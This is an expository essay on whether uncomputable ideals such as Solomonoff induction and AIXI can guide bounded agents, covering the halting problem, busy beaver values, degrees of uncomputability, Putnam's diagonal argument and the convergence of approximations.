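# Whether uncomputable ideals of rationality and value can guide bounded agents

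## What an uncomputable ideal is, and what it would mean to be guided by one

An ideal of rationality specifies how a perfect reasoner would predict, choose or value. Some of the most exact ideals are uncomputable, meaning that no computer program can produce all the answers they define, however long it runs and however much memory it has. The best-known examples are Solomonoff induction, an ideal of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal of choice that builds on it. Every actual reasoner, human or machine, is a bounded agent, with finite time, memory and computing power. No bounded agent can follow an uncomputable ideal exactly, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an ideal can still guide one. The answer depends partly on how far from computable the ideal is and partly on what "guide" means.

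### Programs that may never stop

A program is a finite list of instructions for a machine that has as much memory as it needs. On a given input, it either eventually halts or runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines which will happen for any program and any input. No program can do this, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the proof, which is by contradiction. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Then we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program p, runs H to check whether p halts on its own text, and does the opposite, halting if H outputs "does not halt" and looping forever if H outputs "halts". Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H's output was "does not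 halt", and if D runs forever, H's output was "halts". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. A program can still be right about a great many cases, and for any single case there is a trivial program that prints the right answer, but no program can pick the right answer in every case.

A simple procedure can converge on the right answer to whether a program halts. It starts with the guess "does not halt", simulates the program step by step, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program halts within k steps. As k grows, the guess changes at most once, and for every program it is eventually right. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, uses this example to distinguish converging on an answer from knowing that one has reached it. The guess "halts" is final, but the guess "does not halt" may change at the next step, and no computable rule can determine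 how large k must be. Anyone who had such a rule could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps and reading off the guess. Lu shows that it is impossible even to have a computable rule that always stops when the guess is right, without certifying that the guess will not change. Rules of thumb, such as stopping once the guess has stayed the same for a long time, are computable, so each of them fails on some program.

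The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how hard it is to choose k even for tiny programs. It uses Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a small table of "states". S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. This is the k that the guessing procedure needs for these machines, since one still running after S(n) steps will never halt. For one to four states the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1983 the record for five states was 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so anyone who had used the 1983 record as k would have wrongly guessed that this machine never halts.

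For decades nobody knew whether some other five-state machine ran longer before stopping. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that none does. Their proof, which the software Coq checks step by step, covers 181,385,789 machines. It shows by argument that the non-halting ones never stop. Waiting to see would have been hopeless, because one of them settles into its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

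So S(5) is a definite number, and people now know it. The function S as a whole is uncomputable, because no single program gives S(n) for every n. The next value, S(6), exceeds a tower of exponents (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A general rule for k would reduce that conjecture to a finite calculation.

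### Degrees of uncomputability

A quantity is computable if a program can give its value to any requested precision and then stop. Some uncomputable quantities come closer to meeting this standard than others. For example, let a number be 1 if a given program halts and 0 if it doesn't. We can estimate this number by running the program and guessing 0 unless it halts, then switching permanently to 1. The number is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates that rise towards its value and never fall, though we may not be able to tell how close they are. For an upper semicomputable quantity, the estimates fall towards the value and never rise. A quantity that is both is computable, because the gap between the two sets of estimates bounds the error and shrinks towards zero.

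Limit computability is a weaker requirement. The estimates must converge to the value, but they may move away from it before they settle, and no one can tell when they have settled. Suppose the question is whether *exactly one* of two programs halts. The natural guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" when one program halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts as well. When both halt, the first guess was right and further computation made it wrong for a while. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* that each new estimate of a semicomputable quantity is at least as accurate as the one before, but that this is not guaranteed for a quantity that is merely limit computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called yes-or-no questions of this sort "trial-and-error" predicates. According to *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014), they go beyond the computable because at no finite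 time does one know whether more changes are to come.

Some problems are harder still. Logicians rank problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers it takes to state them. "There is a number of steps within which this program halts" has one quantifier and belongs to the first level. "For every input there is a number of steps within which the program halts on it" has two and belongs to the second. The guessing procedure has no reliable basis for an answer to this second question, because confirming a "yes" would require infinitely many successful runs and confirming a "no" would require watching one run that never ends. The third level includes "There is a point in the list of inputs such that, for every input beyond it, there is a number of steps within which the program halts", which means that the program halts on all but finitely many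 inputs. Each level contains problems that are not in any lower level.

In this ranking, the limit computable problems are exactly those that have two second-level statements, one beginning with "there is" and one with "for all". If a program's guesses converge on the true answer, that answer is "yes" just in case there is a stage after which all the guesses are "yes", and also just in case for every stage there is a later one at which the guess is "yes". These are also exactly the problems that a program could solve if it could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions. "Halts on every input" has no second-level statement beginning with "there is", so no program's guesses converge on the right answer in all cases. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, accordingly treat limit computability as the boundary of what an ordinary machine can approximate.

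### Three ideals

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, starts from a universal machine, one that can run any program. Encode the data so far as a string x of zeros and ones. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine, when it reads random bits as its program, prints a string that begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, where "minimal" means that no shorter initial piece of p already produces such output. A program 20 bits long contributes about one part in a million and a program 30 bits long about one part in a billion, so strings with short programs get far more weight. To predict whether the next bit is 1, divide M(x followed by 1) by M(x). In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives the example of a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever, whereas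 printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program with a counter. The result depends on the universal machine, and Neth points out that the second pattern is simpler on a sufficiently contrived one. M is also only a semimeasure, not a full probability measure, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but towards neither continuation of x, so the values of M for the two continuations can add up to less than M(x). The prior is uncomputable because no one can tell which of the programs still running will eventually print x, though adding each program's contribution once it does so gives estimates that only rise.

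AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this from predicting to acting. At each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI weights every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, much as Solomonoff's prior does, and adjusts each weight by how well that environment has predicted the history so far. For each available action, it then calculates the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later turn. It takes the action with the highest total. This adds a maximisation to an uncomputable prediction, and Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that accepts almost the best total is.

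Ideals of value can be uncomputable for a related reason. A value definition is a formal expression that assigns a value to outcomes or actions, whether or not anyone can compute it. Suppose we define a person's values as the goals that figure in the shortest program that reproduces how their brain responds to its inputs. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute it in general, because a shorter candidate may still be running. A search can record the shortest program found so far, and that length can only fall. But a program even one bit shorter may involve quite different goals for the same brain, so a nearly minimal length does not show that the goals are nearly right.

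### Four kinds of guidance

The claim that an uncomputable ideal can guide a bounded agent has at least four meanings. The ideal might be something for the agent to imitate, something to approach by degrees, a standard for comparing the methods people actually use, or a source of advice suited to the agent's limits. Each needs its own argument, because establishing one does little to establish the others.

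Imitation means giving the ideal's own answers. No program can do this for every input if the ideal is uncomputable, but one can succeed on a restricted range. For example, a program that runs every five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps imitates a perfect solver of the halting problem on those machines. One way to try to extend the range is to run an approximation of the ideal and act on its current output. Sterkenburg objects that a predictor has to issue its prediction at some point. If a computable procedure picks that point, the predictor is computable and loses universal reliability, meaning it no longer converges to correct predictions on data from every computable source. If no computable procedure picks it, it is hard to see how the ideal is within reach. The missing rule for k is therefore also an obstacle to using the prior.

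An agent that cannot match an ideal may still hope to get closer to it, but this requires a measure of closeness and a reason to think that a closer agent does better. With the plain halting guess, raising k corrects errors and never introduces one. But when the question is whether exactly one of two programs halts, a larger k can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Leike and Hutter posit that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. This is a reasonable condition on approaching an ideal by computation, but a weak one, because convergence in the limit does not guarantee anything about any particular stage that a bounded agent will reach.

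The condition also does not obviously apply to an ideal that serves only as a yardstick. Solomonoff described his prior as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. To use an ideal this way, we need to be able to tell which of two actual methods falls further short of it, but we do not need to run it. Sometimes a theorem can bound the shortfall, and sometimes the right answers are available for a sample. For example, we can now use the list of five-state machines to score a program that guesses about halting. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's standard distinguishes between methods well enough to be useful. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on computation under which that predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal. A defender therefore has to justify a particular universal machine first. Universal reliability cannot justify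 that choice, because the Solomonoff predictors for all universal machines share it.

Advice suited to an agent's limits may not resemble the ideal's own behaviour at all. A reasoner with unlimited computation has no use for shortcuts, time limits or stored results, so a description of what it does contains no instructions about them. A perfect solver of the halting problem would give the answer, but a bounded one needs to know how long to simulate a machine before looking for a proof that it never halts, and which kind of proof to try first. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, passed each machine through a sequence of "deciders", each able to settle some family of cases in reasonable time, and wrote individual proofs for the thirteen machines that remained. To derive such a procedure from an ideal, one has to add premises about what resources computation uses and which cases the agent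 is likely to meet.

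## How closely Solomonoff induction can be approximated in principle

### The regret bound

Solomonoff's prior is attractive because of a guarantee that it shares with every predictor that pools many sources of data. A source μ is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite bit string, and therefore to each possible next bit. Each source i in a list gets a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ assigns to a string x the weighted sum of the sources' probabilities for x.

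The usual score for such predictors is the log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that then occurred loses −log₂ p bits, so a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/4 costs two, and a confident forecast that turns out right costs almost nothing. The losses over a string add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigns to the whole string. The mixture's regret against source i is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of someone who used source i from the start. It takes three lines to bound this regret:

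$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x)\;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\; -\log_2 w(i)-\log_2\mu_i(x)$$

$$L_\xi(x)-L_i(x)\;\le\; -\log_2 w(i)$$

The first line holds because the sum includes source i's term and no term is negative. The second takes logarithms and changes the sign, and the third moves source i's loss to the left. The bound does not depend on x, so it holds for strings of any length, even if an adversary chooses the data, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) allow in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a source has a weight of one in a million, the mixture's loss exceeds that source's by at most about 20 bits, whether the data are a thousand bits long or a trillion.

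For a computable sequence, this implies a limit on the total error. Suppose a self-delimiting program (one that marks its own end) of k bits generates the sequence. Then the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the wrong next bit, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) recall this bound in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a 1,000-bit program, it is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must tend to zero.

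The guarantee is weaker when only some of the bits follow a rule. In 00 11 00 00 11, for example, the second bit of each pair repeats the first, but the first may be random. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the errors on bits fixed by a computable pattern still tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov later proved that for some patterns the sum of these errors is infinite, although the sum of their squares is finite.

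If the list contains every computable source and the data come from one of them, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones. This is universal reliability. A second reading, which Sterkenburg calls optimality, requires no assumptions about the world. Any method that people can follow is presumably computable, even if nature is not, and the mixture does almost as well as every such method on any data. But this reading also requires that people can follow the mixture itself, and they can't, because it isn't computable.

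### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor is reliable on every computable sequence. He was attacking the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal measure of how strongly evidence confirms a prediction.

Every computable predictor P fails on some computable sequence, which can be built one bit at a time. Each bit is 0 if P, given the earlier bits, assigns a probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1. Otherwise it is 1. The sequence is computable because generating it takes only P and a comparison. P assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to every bit that occurs, so it never converges on the right predictions, and its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The source that assigns this sequence probability 1 has no loss, so after n steps P's regret against that source is at least n bits.

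(A program that can compute P's forecasts only to a given precision cannot always tell whether one is exactly 1/2. It can still always find a bit with a probability below 0.51, which serves just as well.)

The adversarial sequence can be simple. After k ones in n bits, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. Before any data this is 1/2, so the construction picks 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the construction picks 0. The probability then returns to 1/2 and the next bit is 1, after which it rises to 3/5 and the next bit is 0. The result is the alternating sequence 101010…, in which Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

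Adding a source that predicts alternation to the mixture repairs this failure, but the new mixture has its own adversarial sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a predictor that makes the opposite forecasts with high confidence takes about as long to compute as the original predictor. Adding many such predictors to the mixture greatly increases the computing time, and the enlarged mixture still has infinite regret relative to another such predictor.

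The same argument shows that the mixture over all computable sources is uncomputable. If it were computable, its adversarial sequence would be too, and the source for that sequence would have some positive weight w in the mixture. The regret bound would then cap the mixture's total loss on the sequence at −log₂ w. But the mixture loses at least one bit per step, so its total loss exceeds this cap after finitely many steps.

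Carnap could reply that a predictor need not detect every computable pattern. When Putnam gave the example of a law that makes the prime-numbered positions in a series red, Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. He wanted to allow only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A restriction of this kind makes a computable mixture possible, since a program can mix any sources that it can list. But the mixture is then not universal, and the loss can be serious, because the sources Carnap would exclude include some whose patterns people would notice.

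Putnam thought that working scientists escape the diagonal argument because they rely on theories that somebody proposes. His model scientist accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, and will settle on the true one if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that this describes a framework for methods, not a particular method. Once a computable rule fixes which hypotheses are proposed and in what order, the argument applies to scientists as well. The same is true of a mixture, with its list of sources in place of the list of hypotheses.

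### A class that contains its own universal member

Solomonoff avoided the argument by enlarging the class of sources until it included the mixture, an approach Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. A similar move works in the theory of computable functions. If a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give an answer for every whole number, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer. But g would differ from every function on the list, so the list would be incomplete. If the list instead contains all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs, then g is on it, say as number m. On input m, g would have to output one more than its own output, but there is no contradiction because g never outputs anything on that input.

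Any program that prints output as it reads random bits defines a source, just as the universal machine defines M. If the program can stall partway, the source may be only a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string. These sources are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list them all because it doesn't have to check which of the programs defining them stall. The weighted sum of all these semimeasures is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

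The Solomonoff prior M is a mixture of this kind. It satisfies the regret bound against every member of the class, including every computable source, and it belongs to the class itself. Putnam's construction cannot be carried out against M. Choosing each bit requires finding a continuation with at most half the probability, but our estimates of M only rise, so we can never confirm from them that a value is small.

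Sterkenburg doubts that this class of semimeasures is a natural account of the possible prediction methods. It is hard to say what the missing probability in a semimeasure means. Some authors treat it as the chance that the data will end. But the framework was supposed to be universal because any prediction problem can be encoded in bits, and it is unclear why the end of the data should be an exception.

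### Why the escape fails for predictions

A more serious difficulty is that nobody predicts with M(x) alone. The prediction that the next bit will be 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by 1, and although both of its terms rise towards their true values, the ratio can move either way. Suppose that the estimates pass through three stages:

| Stage | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimate of M(x) | Prediction of 1 |
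|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Between the first stage and the second, programs with a total weight of 0.10 finish printing x, which raises only the denominator. By the third stage the same programs have also printed a 1, which raises only the numerator. Neither estimate of M ever falls or becomes less accurate. But if 0.75 is the true prediction, the ratio moves away from it before moving closer, and anyone who stopped at the second stage would bet on the wrong bit.

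The ratio converges because M(x) is never zero. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives a formula for how errors in the numerator and denominator affect the ratio. If the true values are 0.15 and 0.20 and both estimates are within 0.01, the prediction is within about 0.09 of 0.75. The formula doesn't help decide when to stop, because nobody can tell when the estimates are within 0.01. The required accuracy also becomes extreme as data accumulate. For a patternless string of 1,000 bits, M(x) is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the estimated ratio means little until both errors are much smaller than that.

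No program can produce estimates that rise toward the prediction without ever falling, as Sterkenburg shows in a short proof. Suppose there were such a program. We run it in parallel on the strings 1, 11, 111, and so on, estimating the probability that the next bit is 1, until one estimate exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because 111… is computable and the predictor converges on it. Since the estimates only rise, the true prediction after that string is also above 1/2. We put a 0 there, then continue with ones and repeat the search to place the next 0. The search always succeeds, because any finite string followed by endless ones is computable. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each at a place where the predictor gave 1 a probability above 1/2. The predictor therefore doesn't converge on this sequence, although it is supposed to converge on every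 computable one.

Estimates that only fall would not work either, and Putnam's original construction is enough to show this. The probabilities of the two options for the next bit add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. A program could wait until the estimate for one of the bits fell below 0.51, choose that bit, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor never converged.

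The predictions are therefore only limit computable. Enlarging the class again, to include all limit computable predictors, does not give it a universal member. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument still works if the program that builds the sequence can consult an oracle for halting questions. By the same reasoning, the two diagonal proofs together show that enlarging the class fails at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Levin's class has a universal member for the probabilities of whole strings, but no class of this kind has one for predictions.

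### How uncomputable each version is

M is not the only version of Solomonoff's prior, and the versions differ in how far from computable they are. The most common change repairs the missing probability. Solomonoff's normalisation, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define it, sets the value of the empty string to 1 and then extends each string x by a bit a according to

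$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Suppose that M(x) is 0.20, M(x1) is 0.15 and M(x0) is 0.03. The unnormalised predictions are 0.75 for 1 and 0.15 for 0, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to programs that print x and then stall. Normalisation divides this 0.10 between the two bits in proportion to their predictions, which gives about 0.83 and 0.17. The odds of 1 against 0 remain five to one. Normalisation never lowers a string's value, so the regret bound still holds.

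A stricter repair throws out every program that prints only finitely many bits. This gives the measure mixture:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{y\ \text{of length}\ n} M(xy)$$

A program that prints x and then five more bits contributes to the sum up to n = 5 and drops out after that. The values for x0 and x1 now add up to the value for x, but the value of the empty string is still below 1, so a normalised version multiplies everything by a constant. Leike and Hutter located all four versions in the arithmetical hierarchy:

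| Version | Value of a string | Prediction of what follows it |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| M, normalised | Limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable | Limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| Measure mixture | Not limit computable; upper semicomputable with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle, but neither lower nor upper semicomputable with one |
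| Measure mixture, normalised | Limit computable with a halting oracle, but neither lower nor upper semicomputable with one | The same |

A program's estimates converge for everything in the first two rows, but only those in the top left cell never get worse. Once M is normalised, it no longer has rising estimates, even for whole strings. The normalised values of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1, so subtracting rising estimates for all the other strings from 1 would give falling estimates for x. Having both rising and falling estimates would make the value computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

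No ordinary program can produce estimates of the measure mixture that converge in every case. A program's weight belongs in the sum only if the program goes on printing forever, which means that for every length there is a number of steps after which it has printed that many symbols. A program with an oracle for halting questions could compute the total weight of the programs that print at least n symbols, and these totals fall towards the right value as n grows. Even with the oracle, estimates of the mixture's predictions converge but may move away from the right value first.

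Leike and Hutter proved the negative results in the last two rows only for specially built universal machines. Their machine contains a program for each question of the form "for every k, is there an i such that…?". The nth program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then searches for a suitable i for each k in turn and prints another zero each time it finds one. It prints forever only if the answer is yes. The machine otherwise treats zeros and ones symmetrically, so the measure mixture gives that opening string and the same string with zeros and ones swapped equal values if the answer is no, and values that differ by 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ if the answer is yes. A program whose estimates converged to the mixture's values could therefore also produce guesses that converged to the correct answer to every such question, which no program can do. On other universal machines the measure mixture might in principle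 be easier to approximate, but that can't be assumed.

So the versions that look better as probability assignments are harder to approximate. Only one of the eight entries, the value M gives to a whole string, has estimates that improve steadily. A predictor needs the entry next to it, which is M's conditional probability for what comes next given the string so far.

### When to stop

Sterkenburg argues that no computable rule for when to stop can preserve universal reliability, and Putnam's construction shows why. The rule might be to run for n² steps after n bits of data, or to stop once the ratio has changed by less than 0.001 over the last million steps. Either way, the approximation and the rule together form one computable predictor, and the construction yields a computable sequence on which it fails at every step. Tossing coins to choose the stage does not help, because the average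 forecast is then computable and the construction applies to it. An uncomputable rule might preserve reliability, but no program could follow it.

A defender might give up on approximation and keep M purely as a standard. Sterkenburg replies that the plain mixture over all computable sources would then do at least as well. It is also universally reliable, is a genuine probability assignment, and rests on a more natural assumption about where data come from. The main reason to prefer M, despite its stalling programs and missing probability, was that it is closer to computable, so the case for M in particular depends on how useful its approximations are.

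The best defence of limit computable approximations is that they can be useful even if nobody knows when they are accurate. Leike describes a limit computable function as one with an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. The stopping argument shows that every computable stopping rule fails on some computable sequence, but a rule could still succeed on nearly all the sequences anyone cares about, so the argument does not refute this defence. The defender still needs a guarantee that applies at a finite stage.

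Ebtekar and colleagues offer a computable approximation. It runs all programs in parallel and gives those that share a particular n-bit beginning a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. A 20-bit predictor then gets about a millionth of the time, so the approximation needs about a million times as long as that predictor would need alone. Given that time, it can predict nearly as well as any predictor that is both short and fast. This guarantee doesn't cover Putnam's adversarial sequence, because computing that sequence takes about as long as running the whole approximation, and no single program gets more than a fraction of that time. A larger time allowance would cover this sequence, but there would then be a new adversarial sequence that takes even longer to compute. More computation therefore extends the guarantee to more sources, although no computable allowance covers all of them.

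However, this guarantee requires a slowdown by a factor of about 10³⁰ for a predictor that takes 100 bits to write down, and most useful predictors are far longer. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce the length by measuring it from an "information vantage point", where a program can look up any software or data already available. A long predictor stored on a disk then counts as short because its address is short. This makes the guarantee more relevant to real methods, but the predictor's strengths then come from whoever wrote it, and the approximation chooses among methods that people already have.

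They also prove a bound on how far other methods could outdo the ideal, M. This matters for whether M should be our ideal, because M has its own adversarial sequence, which no program can generate, and some limit computable predictor will eventually predict that sequence well. If we stop any anytime algorithm after t steps, its total loss can be lower than M's by at most the number of bits needed to specify t, plus the information that the algorithm's own program contains about the data, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. A limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes little more than 100 bits to specify, so no feasible running time gives a rival much of an advantage over M. If the algorithm's answers have already settled by time t, the first term can be much smaller, because we can replace t with a later time that has a short description, such as the moment when a particular busy beaver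 machine halts.

This is good evidence that M can serve as a standard for judging predictors, since no method that people could run will beat it by much unless it starts with information that M lacks. But the result doesn't limit how much worse than M an approximation of it can be, and only the guarantee for short and fast predictors bears on that.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that approximation can preserve a predictor's average performance while substantially degrading its performance on individual tasks. This can happen because sources with low weight barely affect the average. For a source with weight 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, an approximation could lose an extra 1,000 bits and raise its average loss by only a thousandth of a bit. The regret bound limits the exact mixture's loss on the same source to 20 bits more than the source's own. People usually need to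 predict data from one source, not an average over all possible sources, so a small average error is poor evidence that an approximation will predict well for them.

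## What a computable substitute for Solomonoff induction keeps and loses

There are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine, and no program can compute any of them. Defenders typically reply that the choice of machine matters little because the priors converge as data accumulate, and that uncomputability matters little because programs can approximate the priors. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge.

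### Why the exact priors agree in the long run

In Neth's example of ten zeros, an ordinary machine and a contrived one lead to opposite predictions. If the program for endless zeros is 20 bits shorter than its rival on the ordinary machine, it gets about a million times the weight. If the two lengths are swapped on the contrived machine, that machine's prior favours a one just as strongly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar puzzle about emeralds, which might all be green or all be "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue otherwise. Simplicity favours "green" only in a language where "grue" isn't a basic term.

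The disagreement has a limit because each machine can simulate the other. Suppose machine U can run any program written for machine V after reading a fixed introduction of c bits. Every V-program then has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer, so for every string x

$$M_U(x)\;\ge\;2^{-c}\,M_V(x)$$

In this case M_U *dominates* M_V, meaning that on any data, the total log loss of M_U exceeds that of M_V by at most c bits. M_V also dominates M_U, with a different constant.

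Dominance implies a weaker relation, absolute continuity. A probability assignment p is absolutely continuous with respect to q if q gives positive probability to every event that p does, including events about the whole infinite sequence, such as "every bit is 0". David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that p then gives probability 1 to the following outcome: as the data grow, the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, shrinks to zero. Statisticians then say that p and q *merge*. The Solomonoff priors fit the theorem if we treat their missing probability as the chance that the data end. Since each dominates the others, each gives probability 1 to merging with any other.

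Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. These sequences must be uncomputable, because both predictors converge to the truth on any computable sequence.

The theorem also gives no limit on how much data the priors need before they agree. We can choose a machine whose prior gives the highest weight to a program that switches from zeros to ones after a thousand bits, or after a trillion. Any particular pair of priors will merge on data from a computable source, but at every finite stage some Solomonoff prior assigns high probability to the pattern breaking at the next bit. Neth grants for the sake of argument that agreement in the long run is valuable, and asks whether computable approximations to Solomonoff priors also reach it.

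### Two computable predictors that never agree

Solomonoff induction's merging guarantee may not survive in a computable substitute, because of Putnam's diagonal argument. For any computable predictor, the argument constructs a sequence in which the predictor gives each successive bit a probability of about one half or less, and so gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. A second computable predictor may give that same sequence positive probability. The second is then not absolutely continuous with respect to the first, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that the second assigns probability one to their predictions merging.

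Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that the failure can be extreme. If q is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, then q gives positive probability to the two *polarising*, meaning that their total variation distance tends to 1 as both are updated on the same data.

A small example shows how this happens. Let p be the uniform predictor, which always gives the next bit even odds. Let q put half its weight on the hypothesis that every bit is 0 and half on the uniform predictor. After n zeros, q gives the next zero the probability

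$$\frac{1+2^{-(n+1)}}{1+2^{-n}}$$

and the total variation distance between p and q is 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

| Zeros observed | p's probability of another zero | q's probability of another zero | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8333 | 0.6667 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9848 | 0.9697 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |

The predictors never agree if the zeros continue forever, but if a 1 appears, q drops its first hypothesis and the two agree exactly from then on. At the outset, q gives polarisation a probability of one half. But p is absolutely continuous with respect to q, so someone who uses p is certain that the two will merge, and remains certain however many zeros arrive.

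The example proves that two computable predictors can disagree forever on a very simple sequence, but not that serious substitutes for Solomonoff induction would, since nobody would propose the uniform predictor p as one. Two programs that run thousands of short hypotheses on slightly different machines would both include "all zeros", so their predictions would converge on that sequence. It is also clear from the data which predictor in the example is doing better, since after ten zeros p has a cumulative log loss of ten bits and q just under one.

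Neth concludes that convergence is no longer guaranteed. The disagreement may come from the choice of machine, or from two different ways of approximating the prior for one machine, so finding the "right" machine would not remove it. We could accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. They would then all give probability zero to the same computable sequences, which amounts to ruling those sequences out before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make such an assumption unnecessary.

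A defender might reply that the approximations are only calculating tools and that an agent's real credences are those of the exact prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

### Why being an approximation is not enough

The word "approximation" also excludes very little because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limit on computation.

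Such a machine can use the first bit of its program to select between two modes. If the bit is 0, the machine uses the remaining random bits to generate data with P's probabilities. If it is 1, the machine acts as an ordinary universal machine but idles for a very long time before printing each symbol. The machine can run every program, so its prior is a Solomonoff prior. But if a time limit expires during the idling, only the first mode will have printed anything, and after normalisation the approximation is P. P could be Laplace's rule or a rule that always predicts that the current pattern will break tomorrow.

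This undermines the idea that we can understand progress in machine learning as an approach to Solomonoff's ideal, because that description would fit whatever methods people had developed. The objection is weaker against someone who names a machine and a limit before looking at the predictor, since the ideal then does exclude some predictors. But Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is weak. It is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible, weighted by simplicity, and every predictor favours what is simple under *some* way of measuring description length.

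Choosing a natural machine is the most direct reply. It would rule out the idling machine and the one that favours "grue". But universal reliability gives no reason to prefer one machine to another, so the choice needs a separate argument.

The choice also has large practical effects. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives a formula for the time that a universal search takes to find a solution h:

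$$\text{search time}=2^{\ell(h)}\,T(h)$$

Here T(h) is the time it takes to run the solution and ℓ(h) is its length in bits under the chosen encoding. If a piece of code has often been useful, we can give it a short name. Replacing a 50-bit piece with a 10-bit name makes the search about a trillion times faster for any solution that uses the piece once. Other solutions must become longer, because short names are limited. An encoding that suits past problems is natural in a useful sense, but it relies on future problems resembling them.

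Another reply is to compete only against predictors within some resource limit. The time-sharing predictor that Ebtekar and colleagues describe competes with programs that are both short and fast. More generally, if two computable mixtures give positive weight to every source in a fixed list, both converge to the correct predictions on data from any source in the list, and so to each other. The regret bound also holds, and neither result requires an uncomputable object. However, the list leaves out some computable sources. Neth is right that excluding them is a substantive assumption, but people can state and examine it.

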